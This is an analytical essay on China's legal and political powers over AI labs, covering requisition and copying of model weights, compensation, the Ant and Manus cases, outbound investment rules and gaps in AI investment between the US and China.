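Other parts of the draft support a narrow reading. Articles 45 and 47, on military production, list technology, data and software separately from equipment and materials. The definition of civilian resources doesn't include those words, so weights, code and training data probably fall outside it. A government lawyer could reply that the National Defense Law covers "other property", which is broader.

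Even the narrow reading may not protect a lab, because a lab's servers are clearly equipment. Officials could requisition the servers, copy the weights and return the machines. The draft requires them to return property after use, but not to delete copies. A temporary requisition of hardware could therefore give the state permanent use of a model without expropriation.

Article 10 of the draft requires anyone who learns a company's trade secrets during mobilization work to keep them confidential and not illegally pass them to others. This should stop an official from giving the weights to a rival lab without authorization, but it would not stop the military from using them.

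The question hardly matters for many Chinese models because their developers have already released the weights. A lab has more to lose if officials take its unreleased models, its training data, or the code and experimental records that would help someone build the next model.

### What labs must do for the military

Two new articles worry technology companies most. The first, Article 7, concerns data. In the April draft, it was a single sentence requiring the state to build a data service system suited to mobilization. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) says the final version explicitly authorizes the state to collect any data closely related to mobilization from any Chinese entity. 愛傳媒 also says it allows the state to collect data, so the legislature may have expanded the article after April. Datenna concludes that no meaningful legal barrier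 remains between company data and the military. This goes further than 愛傳媒's account, and Datenna has an interest in making Chinese companies sound risky because it sells background checks on them.

Article 8 is mostly a statement of policy. According to China Daily, it commits the state to promoting advanced technology in mobilization and developing "national defense mobilization capabilities in emerging fields". It could justify later regulations on AI, but it doesn't by itself transfer anything to the state.

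The more concrete duties concern military production. Under Article 45 of the draft, a company that takes on mobilization tasks such as military research or production has to keep reserves of the technology, data and software it needs for them. After a mobilization order, Article 47 requires the suppliers of such companies to serve military needs first. An AI lab that sells a coding model to a missile manufacturer might have to put that manufacturer ahead of its other customers. The draft requires the state to compensate companies for direct economic losses from military tasks, but it doesn't require compensation for their suppliers.

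Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* concludes from these articles that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is "a mobilizable asset". That is probably right in the sense that officials could demand access to it in a crisis. But the duty to keep reserves applies only to companies with military tasks, so a lab that sells chatbots to consumers doesn't automatically have to keep them.

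Officials could extend military requirements to more labs by adding frontier models to a catalogue of products closely related to defense. Companies that make a listed product must design it to military requirements even in peacetime, and government departments must consult the military before the design is final. Developers of listed models would therefore lose some control over how they built them.

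The draft also lets the state assign specialists to defense service regardless of the usual age limits. Their employers keep paying their wages, so a lab could end up paying engineers who were working for the army.

A mobilization also allows the government to take control of whole industries, including finance, telecommunications and information networks. The draft's chapter on these special measures has no compensation clause. According to Datenna, the final law requires such measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely. Russia took similar control of foreign companies in 2023, when it put the Russian subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management", according to Kwiatkowski in *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*. The owner of a company under such control may keep the shares but lose any say over the business.

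### Access without a change of owner

Some laws let the state use or inspect a company's technology without a mobilization or taking ownership. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. They can also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but must return them and pay for their use. Article 25 compensates anyone who loses property by helping.

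The law doesn't specify whether "assistance" could include handing over a model. The phrase "in accordance with the law" ought to limit what agencies can ask for, but a company has little chance of enforcing that limit if the request is secret. Companies must also keep secret any intelligence work they learn of, so outsiders can't tell how often agencies use this power.

The Data Security Law (2021) may offer a clearer legal basis for obtaining a model's weights. It defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which covers a file of model parameters. Article 35 allows police and state security agencies to obtain data to protect national security or investigate crime. They must first go through a strict approval process, and companies must cooperate. The article contains nothing about payment.

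Compulsory patent licensing is much less useful to the state. In a national emergency, or when the public interest requires it, China's patent office can let someone else use a patented invention without the owner's consent. The user must pay a reasonable fee, and the owner can challenge the amount in court. But a patent covers an invention its owner has already described in public, and a license to use a patented training method doesn't include the trained model, its code or its data, which labs protect mainly by keeping them secret.

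### What a copied model is worth

Suppose a lab spends $500 million training a model, keeps the weights private and sells access. The model is worth $2 billion to the lab's owners. After a mobilization order, a provincial government requisitions the lab's servers for five days. Military engineers copy the weights, and the government returns the servers undamaged.

The figures below are invented, but the proportions are reasonable for a lab of this size.

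| Possible loss | Amount | Would it count as a direct economic loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers out of use for five days | $1.5 million | Probably |
| Staff time spent helping the engineers | $0.2 million | Probably |
| Cost of training the model | $500 million | No, because the lab still has the model |
| License the military might have bought | $40 million | Doubtful |
| Fall in the model's value if rivals also get it | $800 million | Probably not, because it consists of future profits |

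The lab would receive about $1.7 million, or 0.34% of what it spent on training. If the government paid this in full and on time, it would have met its obligations.

The lab's best argument would be that compensation must be "fair and reasonable", and that a fair price for using a model is what a customer would have paid. But the draft applies this standard to direct economic losses and doesn't create a separate right to payment for use. Article 117 of the Civil Code isn't limited to direct losses, though to rely on it the lab would first have to persuade a court that its weights are movable property.

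How much harm this does to the owners depends on what happens to the copy. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of the risk of seizure, that the state has a one-in-five chance of acting after a success. If *d* is the share of the model's value that the owners lose, and *c* the share of that loss the state pays back, they can expect

*pV* × [1 − *qd*(1 − *c*)].

If the military pays nothing but keeps the copy to itself, the owners lose at most a $40 million sale (*d* = 0.02), and the risk reduces their expected return by only 0.4%. If the state pays nothing and shares the model with rivals, the owners lose $800 million (*d* = 0.4), and the risk reduces their expected return by 8%. The 20% reduction from the earlier calculation applies only if the state takes the only copy and pays nothing (*d* = 1).

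Seizing a model outright would harm its owners more than copying it, but it would also give them a stronger claim to compensation. If the state took the model and made the lab delete its own copy, the lab could at least demand the cost of training a replacement. That might be $500 million on the day of the seizure but much less two years later if training methods had improved, so the owners would also have to argue about the valuation date. Officials who want the benefits of a model at the lowest legal cost therefore have reason to copy it and leave the original alone.

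### What a court could do

China's Administrative Litigation Law lets owners sue over a decision to expropriate or requisition their property, or over the compensation. But courts can't hear cases about acts of state in fields such as national defense, so the lab in this example couldn't challenge the mobilization order. It could probably challenge the provincial government's decision on compensation, although officials might argue that the whole operation was an act of state.

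If the court accepted the case, it could order the government to decide on compensation or to pay more. A judge might also order the army to delete its copy of the weights, but couldn't easily check that the army had complied, and the engineers would remember what they had learned.

Delay would also hurt the lab. Under Article 75 of the draft, legal deadlines and proceedings can be paused if a mobilization order makes it impossible for them to continue normally. This protects a lab from missing a deadline during a war, but the lab may have to wait until the war is over for its case to resume, and by then its model could be obsolete.

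Proving that officials acted illegally might not get the lab much more money. Under the State Compensation Law, the government has to return property it took unlawfully, or pay for it if it is gone, but for most other damage it pays only direct losses. Under a 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, direct losses include the income a commercial vehicle loses while it is off the road. The lab could argue by analogy that they also include sales it lost while the government held its servers. The interpretation would not obviously help it get compensation for customers who later moved to a rival with the same model.

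Under the draft, superiors can discipline officials who refuse to register the property they take or give the owner a receipt, or who don't return it or compensate the owner properly. This may matter more than lawsuits, because Chinese courts have no meaningful independence from the Communist Party, according to Domino Theory. An owner's chances of being compensated therefore depend on whether higher officials want the local government to pay.

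The US government can also compel companies to help with national defense. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make firms accept government orders and fill them first, and can allocate materials and facilities, but the firms are still paid. The Act originally let the government requisition property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would update and renew the Act. *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Davidson, 2026) proposes a rewrite with sections on priorities, production and foreign investment, but none on requisition. Other American laws still let the president take over a plant that refuses military orders. The Constitution requires just compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection can extend to trade secrets. American courts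 also usually base the payment on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a lab might have trouble proving a large loss there too if the government had only copied its model. But the lab could argue its case in courts that have ruled against a president in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made Harry Truman return the steel mills the government had seized.

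### Bad law or weak enforcement?

The Constitution, the Civil Code and the National Defense Law all require the state to pay for what it expropriates or requisitions, and the 2026 revision kept compensation in the title of the relevant chapter. The claim that China can take a company's technology "without compensation" is therefore wrong as a description of these laws. It is closer to the truth for compelled assistance, because the duty to hand over data comes with no promise of payment, and the intelligence law provides compensation for lost property rather than for the help itself.

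If the state copied a lab's model, an honest official and an independent judge could apply the draft as written and still award the lab almost nothing, because the state pays only for direct losses and the lab would have hardly any. Weak enforcement is also a problem, but better courts would help more if the state took the only copy. The law would then support a large claim, and the remaining problem would be making the government pay it.

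So a founder has reason to worry about losing control of a model, even if officials obey the law. But the state may rarely need its strongest powers. Beijing researchers cited by Domino Theory estimate that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, mainly because civilian firms are hard to mobilize. Officials could copy a frontier model's weights in a few days, but they would need the lab's staff to build the next version. This supports the Cairo Review's view that officials have good reason to leave ownership alone.

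## What has the state actually done to AI companies?

In the best-known actions against AI companies, Chinese officials have taken small shareholdings, pressured companies over chips and foreign investors, and ordered the American company Meta to give up a startup it had already bought. None of these actions was a formal expropriation or requisition of a model, its code or its training data. The state could have taken something without outsiders knowing, since companies have to keep secret any intelligence work they learn of.

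Such measures can cost owners a great deal without entitling them to compensation. Chinese law provides for compensation when the state expropriates or requisitions property, but a company that loses a buyer or a stock-market listing still has its property.

| Action | Who decided | What the company or its owners lost | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, 2021 | State-backed investors, with ByteDance's agreement | 1% of the shares and one of three board seats | The investors bought the shares |
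| Pressure over chips, 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration and other officials | Free choice of supplier | None known |
| Warnings about American capital, 2026 | Chinese authorities | Access to some investors | None known |
| Halt to Ant Group's listing, 2020 | The Shanghai exchange, after regulators stepped in | At least $34 billion in new capital | None, though people who had applied for shares got refunds |
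| Order to undo the sale of Manus, 2026 | The state planning agency's security review office | Meta lost the company, and the founders lost a foreign buyer | Earlier investors reportedly paid Meta $2 billion |

### Party cells and golden shares

The Party's constitution calls for a cell in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to let the cell operate. The cell gives the Party a channel into a private company, but does not come with an automatic seat on the board or a claim on the profits.

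A golden share gives the state more formal power. In April 2021, a firm owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. Such a stake costs the other owners very little, but it lets an official sit in on decisions and sometimes block them.

Stakes like this seem more typical than state control. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) draws on corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of firms such as Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. Cheng and Lim found that the state usually holds a minority stake in private AI companies. It influences big decisions through board seats and preferred shares (which carry special rights), while private managers, often the founders, run the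 business day to day.

Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents can't reveal every channel of influence, and they didn't try to measure the effects of that influence. Most of the companies they name are large and established. The state's AI fund invested in DeepSeek only after their paper came out, and its voting rights may give it more influence there than the size of its stake suggests.

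### Who can switch a model off?

Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California San Diego, thinks the Party also wants people inside each company who can shut down its AI systems. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, that it was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could do so.

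Shih infers that DeepSeek has such a team because every major Chinese internet company has one. No one from DeepSeek has confirmed this, but it is plausible, because under the national standard for chatbots, companies are already supposed to employ people to monitor their services. Shih also points to a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology, said China shouldn't go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are.

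What such a team would do matters more than whether it exists. Shih's example is a model that produces material about Falun Gong faster than censors can remove it. Someone would then shut down the public service. DeepSeek would lose some revenue and perhaps some users, but its engineers would still have the model. Someone who could stop a training run could do much more harm to research, but Shih doesn't describe anyone using that power.

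Shih expects Chinese AI to slow down, especially when it creates content, because officials will want people to review what the models produce. Patel objected that companies such as TikTok's owner had become world leaders under the same censorship, and that developers can train a model to avoid forbidden subjects. Shih replied that officials would still want a person to check. That would be a serious burden for an AI video service, but much less of one for a coding model.

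### Pressure over chips and foreign money

Government advice about chips can affect frontier models more directly. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which contributed to a delay. A month later, the newspaper reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

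Both reports relied on anonymous sources, but if the DeepSeek story is right, it is one of the clearest cases of political pressure slowing a leading Chinese lab. The slowdown came from officials' push for a domestic chip industry, not from fear of losing the company. The pressure might still help Chinese labs later if Huawei's chips improve because companies like DeepSeek have to use them.

The government has also begun to intervene in who funds the labs. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot and ByteDance had both received warnings. American rules already bar most such investment, so a Chinese approval requirement would mainly close off what is left, including money from investors who find ways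 around the American rules. It would also make it harder for labs to return to American investors if Washington relaxed its ban.

### How regulators stopped Ant's listing

China's most famous crackdown on a technology company came before the current AI boom. Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. By 2020 it was also arranging enormous numbers of small consumer loans, using data about its users to judge who would repay, while banks supplied almost all of the money. It planned to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong that November, which would have been the world's largest listing.

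On October 24, Jack Ma, who had founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech in Shanghai criticizing the regulators and comparing Chinese banks to pawnshops. Four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on November 2. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant halted the Hong Kong sale as well. The exchange said regulatory changes might leave Ant unable to meet the listing conditions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping personally made the decision.

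Regulators did have a financial reason to worry. Draft rules they published on November 2 would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had been funding about 2%, so the banks would have suffered most of the losses if its borrowers stopped paying. But regulators already knew how Ant worked, and they had approved the listing in October. The timing strongly suggests that Ma's speech mattered.

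The consequences for Ant and Alibaba lasted for years. In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its site. Ant had to reorganize under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 it announced that Ma would give up control, and that July regulators fined it about $1 billion. The planned listing had valued Ant at more than $300 billion. Ant's 2023 offer to buy back some of its shares valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less.

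The state didn't take Ant's shares or software, so it had nothing to compensate the owners for, and governments elsewhere don't usually compensate companies for new regulations either. Politics caused only part of the fall in Ant's value. Its lending business would have been worth less under any sensible rule about who bears losses on loans, and Chinese technology shares fell sharply in those years. Even so, Ant's owners lost far more from regulation than the owners in the earlier example would lose if the army copied their model.

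The campaign soon reached other companies. Days after the ride-hailing firm Didi listed in New York in mid-2021, officials announced an investigation into how it handled data, and the company eventually had to delist. In July 2021, the government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which wiped out most of a large industry. Gordon writes that the Ant and Didi cases chilled China's technology sector for years, until DeepSeek and Manus helped revive it.

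None of these companies was a frontier AI lab, and officials had different reasons for acting in each case. But Ant shows how the two fears in this debate can combine. Its founder lost a listing, and later control of the company, after criticizing officials in public. Someone running an AI lab could reasonably conclude that saying nothing about policy is the safest way to protect the company, which fits Wang's description of how cautious founders have become. Yet after the fine and Ma's fall from favor, Alibaba still built Qwen into one of China's strongest families of models.

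### How officials undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its founders started the company in Wuhan and Beijing. When the agent launched in March 2025, Chinese state media and commentators called Manus the country's next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny.

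That July, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. The move helped it get around American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). It may also have made it easier for Manus to use Nvidia's best chips. Meta bought the company at the end of December for more than $2 billion and said no Chinese ownership would remain.

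Chinese authorities soon announced a review. In March 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to the Financial Times report summarized in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within the country.

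On April 27, the NDRC's office for reviewing the security of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to cancel it. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons. O'Melveny says it was the first time China had used its 2021 rules on security reviews to undo a completed deal. Officials had looked at other laws, including export controls and limits on sending data abroad, but those wouldn't have let them reverse a change of ownership. A competition case would have taken longer and required them to publish their reasons.

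The order also referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any particular company. The law firm O'Melveny reads this as a sign that officials cared more about where the technology and people had come from than about where the company was legally based. If so, a startup that moves abroad after developing its product in China may stay within Beijing's reach for years. O'Melveny suggests that buyers of such startups ask the NDRC for approval before closing the deal.

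Beijing had no obvious way to enforce the order in Singapore or California. But it had power over the founders, and some of the investors who had sold to Meta, such as Tencent, were Chinese companies. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Meta insisted the purchase had complied with the law but obeyed the order. From the beginning of June, it blocked Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

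### Who paid for Manus?

Meta seems to have got its money back. A person close to Manus told the Chinese business news outlet Caixin that Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders had bought the company back for $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus deleted some of the data users had created since the sale and went back to operating independently under its original founders.

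In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026). The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid less than a year before (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). So Meta got its money back but missed the increase in value, while the Chinese investors who bought the company back made a large gain on paper.

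Beijing's action may have cost the founders money even though Manus's valuation rose. Meta paid roughly 20 times Manus's annual revenue, which was then about $100 million. By June annual revenue was about $500 million, and the October investors valued the company at about 8 times that. Investors often pay a lower multiple for a company once most of its fastest growth is over, but this one may also be lower because everyone now knows that Manus can't sell itself to an American company. The founders also spent time unable to leave the country.

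Officials took away the owners' freedom to choose Manus's buyer, but they didn't take the company's value. A founder who expected an American company to pay $3 billion and a Chinese one to pay $2 billion would lose a third of the price if Beijing blocked the American sale. But a founder who planned to list in Hong Kong anyway would lose almost nothing. Manus has considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a Hong Kong listing, though AsiaOne reports that it won't begin that process before 2027.

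This case has limited relevance to frontier models because Manus doesn't train its own. Crellin notes that its agent runs on Western ones. Yet Beijing went to great lengths to keep the company, so officials would probably fight harder to keep a frontier lab such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. The order may also cut Manus off from some American models, because their developers don't allow Chinese companies to use them.

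### Rules against leaving

Five weeks after the Manus order, the State Council published new rules on investing abroad, which took effect on July 1, 2026. The order had treated Meta's purchase as a foreign investment in China, while the new rules cover Chinese investors, technology or data going abroad. They give officials a general legal basis for undoing completed overseas deals, according to The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal*. Officials can review overseas investments and asset transfers for security risks, make investors sell their shares, and fine those who don't comply. The rules also apply to investments in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

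News reports say the rules ban companies from moving staff in sensitive fields abroad without approval, as Manus did. The quoted text, which is a little narrower, forbids investors to transfer technology that is "prohibited from export" by sending technical staff abroad, organizing people to work there, or giving guidance or training across borders. An engineer whose knowledge isn't on a control list might still be able to go. But officials decide what goes on the list, and the rules don't specify which deals count as a threat to national security.

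Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a US consultancy, said that the rules mirror and consolidate those that separate ministries had already issued. Lin thinks the rules are largely meant to stop Chinese firms from selling strategic assets to foreigners. Knobloch reports in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* that Beijing has also investigated possible export control breaches by Manus and other AI startups that moved abroad.

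These rules mostly affect what owners can do with a successful company and don't stop a lab from training a better model. But they give ambitious founders a reason to start abroad, because a founder who incorporates and builds the product in Singapore from the first day has much less to move later. Gordon expects some founders to do this. China would then lose the whole company without having had a chance to block its move.

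### Should foreigners be able to use the best models?

Officials may soon limit what labs can share as well. In June 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and more open, according to a Reuters report cited by Knobloch. Officials also discussed who should be allowed to fund AI startups and whether to make leaking or stealing AI technology a national security offense. RANE, a risk analysis company, says the limits could include export licenses.

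When Reuters reported on the restrictions in July, officials hadn't settled what they would cover, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Two of Reuters' sources thought the restrictions might apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Under their proposal, developers of simple open models would only have to notify the authorities, while advanced models would go through a security review. Labs would either keep the most capable models private or offer them only inside China.

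A rule like that would hurt some labs much more than others. ByteDance earns most of its money from its apps and could keep its best models private without much trouble. Labs such as Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team have won foreign users and a global reputation by letting people download their models, and foreign developers test those models and build on them for free. A lab that could no longer publish its best models might also find it harder to recruit researchers who want others to see their work.

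But the restrictions could also help Chinese labs. Foreign rivals could no longer study the labs' best models closely or copy their methods. The labs could charge for access at home without competing against free copies of their own work. And if the best Chinese models stayed private, outsiders would underestimate how close China was to the frontier.

China is considering limits on foreigners' use of its AI models, and the US has already imposed some. The US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, days after their release, though it later lifted part of the ban. Any harm from such limits would therefore put Chinese labs behind American ones only if Beijing's rules were stricter or lasted longer.

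### What companies get from the state

The same governments that constrain AI companies also spend heavily to help them. Cheng and Lim argue that the state and AI companies collaborate more than most accounts suggest. The central government sets goals, and local governments try to meet them mainly with subsidies, tax breaks and grants rather than orders. Many local governments have also built technology parks where companies can work with universities. In May 2023, a month after the Cyberspace Administration published its alarming draft rules for chatbots, Beijing's city government announced measures to promote general-purpose AI. The city later drew up a plan to build computing infrastructure from 2024 to 2027.

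The Science Ministry has named a group of mostly private companies "AI National Champions" because the government thinks private firms develop new technology faster and better than state-owned ones. This gives the champions some bargaining power. Cheng and Lim say AI companies help shape the rules they have to follow. That is consistent with the softening of the 2023 chatbot rules and the labs' role in drafting the national standard.

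Companies' access to government data is more limited than Beraja and colleagues' study of police contracts might suggest. Cheng and Lim write that contracts and regulations tightly control what companies can do with this data, so many rely on public, synthetic or private data instead. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a firm could learn a great deal from police data while working on a contract, even if it had to leave the data behind afterward. But the restrictions are another reason to doubt that government data gives Chinese language models much of an advantage.

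Cheap credit may matter more, particularly to companies that make hardware. Shih told Patel that a bank can ask a panel of experts under the industry ministry whether an applicant's technology is real. If the panel approves, the bank may lend even to a company that might never make a profit. Local governments also borrow to finance their own startup funds. DeepSeek began mostly with private money, but Shih expected the government to give it as much help as possible, including in finding chips.

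A company that can borrow without showing a profit can attempt projects that private investors would refuse to fund. But the panel may approve weak projects, and Shih says there have been many cases of corruption. Its experts may be good at recognizing a robot that works but much worse at judging an untested idea about how to train a model. So cheap credit should help companies build more of what already exists, but may do little for the research a lab needs to take the lead.

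A small benefit from state support can outweigh a modest political risk. In the earlier example, the risk that the state might copy the owners' model and share it with rivals cut their expected return by 8%. If state support also raised the project's chance of success by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, their expected return would be about 1% higher than with neither the support nor the risk (1.10 × 0.92 ≈ 1.01). These numbers are invented, but a founder who fears the state could reason the same way and still decide that China is the best place to build a company.

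Founders who want state customers, Chinese investors and a Hong Kong listing get most of the state's support and give up little that they wanted, while those who want American investors or a sale to an American company face almost every control that Beijing added in 2026.

### When might Beijing go further?

The Cairo Review calls China's approach steering and expects it to continue in normal times. It says harsher measures could follow a war or crisis over Taiwan, a serious safety or political incident caused by a model, or an indispensable lab's resistance to government guidance. Beijing might also act if the United States made a breakthrough at a time when China depended on private companies that didn't share the state's goals, or if labs came to rely on foreign computing centers or capital in ways it considered unacceptable.

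Manus came fairly close to that last condition. It had moved abroad, taken American money and sold itself to an American company, but officials didn't take it over. They made Meta sell it and let private Chinese investors buy it. This supports the view that Beijing prefers to leave AI companies in private hands, even when it is angry with their owners. But Manus was easy to replace, and its founders went to Beijing when officials summoned them. We don't know how officials would treat the owners of the country's best model if they refused to cooperate during a war.

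The Cairo Review argues that the greater danger for China is that officials gradually steer too much. Each new approval or reporting duty might look reasonable alone, but together they could discourage the experiments and the people that a frontier lab needs. The damage would be harder to notice than a seizure because no single decision would cause it. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips may be an early example, since the company lost time even though officials left its ownership alone.

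## Does the fear of losing a company reduce investment in frontier AI?

Chinese AI companies attracted far less private investment than American ones in 2025. But investors put much more money into Chinese companies in 2026, even as Beijing made Meta give up Manus and tightened its rules on leaving the country. Political risk probably deters some founders and investors, but it hasn't stopped the leading Chinese labs from raising billions of dollars.

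### How much risk can a project bear?

The earlier calculations covered what owners can expect to receive, but not what they have to spend. Subtracting the cost of the project, *I*, gives

expected profit = *pV* × [1 − *q*(1 − *c*)] − *I*.

As before, *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of a success, *q* the chance of seizure afterward and *c* the share of the value that the owners keep or get back.

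Suppose a lab has an even chance of building a model worth $3 billion, and the attempt costs $1 billion.

| Chance of seizure (*q*) | Share kept or compensated (*c*) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $0.5 billion |
| 0.2 | 0 | $0.2 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $0.35 billion |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |

A one-in-five chance of seizure without compensation reduces the expected profit by 60%, because the owners spend the full $1 billion whether or not the state seizes the project. If they are sure to get half the value back, the project still breaks even when the chance of seizure is two in three.

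Seizure risk matters much more for projects with thin margins. If the model would be worth only $2.1 billion, a 5% chance of seizure without compensation would make the project lose money on average. A modest political risk should therefore stop projects that were barely worth starting but not the most promising ones, unless officials are more likely to seize those.

The formula leaves out state subsidies. Here, a $0.3 billion grant would cancel out a one-in-five chance of seizure. The formula also assumes that founders care only about profit and that investors learn only at the end what they will get.

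Many investors sell some of their shares much earlier. Alan Song of SoftBank China Capital said his firm usually sells at least part of its stake once a company's valuation rises far enough, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The sale passes the political risk on those shares to the buyer, who should pay less if the risk seems serious. Selling early therefore protects the first investors only if later ones are less worried about that risk.

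### How large is the investment gap?

The best-known comparison is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses data from the company Quid. It counts private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives two other measures, one from the OECD and one from the bank's own researchers.

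| Measure for 2025 | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 times |
| Private investment in generative AI (Stanford HAI) | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 times |
| Newly funded AI companies (Stanford HAI) | 1,953 | 161 | 12 times |
| Share of the world's AI venture capital (OECD) | 75% | 5% | 15 times |
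| Companies' capital spending on AI (J.P. Morgan) | $490 billion | $98 billion | 5 times |

The gap is much smaller for capital spending, partly because large companies pay for a lot of Chinese AI themselves. When Alibaba uses its own revenue to develop Qwen, there is no financing round for Quid to record. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, China's best-known lab, from its profits until 2026, so the 2025 figure presumably includes nothing for DeepSeek.

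The Stanford figures also leave out government money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid counts for China from 2013 to 2025. With this much state money, total investment could hold up even if political risk were driving private investors away.

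The American lead in private AI investment widened in 2025 mostly because American investment rose so quickly. It grew by 160%, while Chinese investment grew by 32%. Working backward from those rates, I estimate that American investment was about 12 times China's in 2024, so the ratio roughly doubled in a year. Fear of the Chinese government can't explain why Americans invested so much more at home.

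Chinese investment had fallen before that, though. The same figures imply that China's total for 2024 was about $9.4 billion, slightly below its average since 2013, even though AI had become far more important. This would fit with investors losing confidence after the crackdown on Ant, Didi and the tutoring companies. But private investment in AI fell by 28% worldwide between 2021 and 2023, so Chinese investment would probably have fallen anyway. To measure the crackdown's effect, a researcher would have to show that funding fell further in China than in similar countries, and further in the industries regulators had attacked.

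### Did Chinese entrepreneurs stop starting companies?

In September 2024, the Financial Times published figures from the Chinese data provider IT Juzi showing that the number of new start-ups had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, with only 260 so far in 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. An executive in Beijing told the newspaper, "The whole industry has just died before our eyes." Other founders and investors, speaking anonymously, were similarly gloomy.

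IT Juzi's own founder then disputed the conclusion, saying the data didn't cover all start-ups. Others in the industry also called the figures unreliable in Yicai Global's *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (2024). Counts like this can mislead if the database adds companies only when they first raise money. Recent years will then always seem to show a collapse, because many young companies haven't raised any yet.

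Western databases can miss even large Chinese companies. In *No, the Chinese Start-Up World Is Not Collapsing*, yiqinfu used Chinese-language sources to check a list of unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) compiled by the American firm CB Insights. The list had only three new Chinese unicorns for the first half of 2021, compared with 126 American ones. yiqinfu found that CB Insights had missed more than 90% of the new Chinese unicorns in 2020 and 2021. However, some of the missing companies were divisions spun off by JD, Didi and other large companies, so they are weak evidence of whether new founders were willing to take risks.

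Poor data probably can't explain most of the gap in funding. Quid may be more thorough than CB Insights was, but its finding that Britain had more newly funded AI companies than China in 2025 (172 against 161) looks suspicious. Even if Quid had missed half of China's private AI investment, though, the American total would still be more than 11 times as large. IT Juzi's count for China is higher, but it still puts Chinese AI funding for all of 2025 below about $45 billion, less than a sixth of the American figure.

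Financial Times interviews and company counts suggest that Chinese venture capital was in serious trouble by 2024. But the counts overstate the collapse, and neither source shows how much of the trouble came from fear of the state.

### Fear or a bad market?

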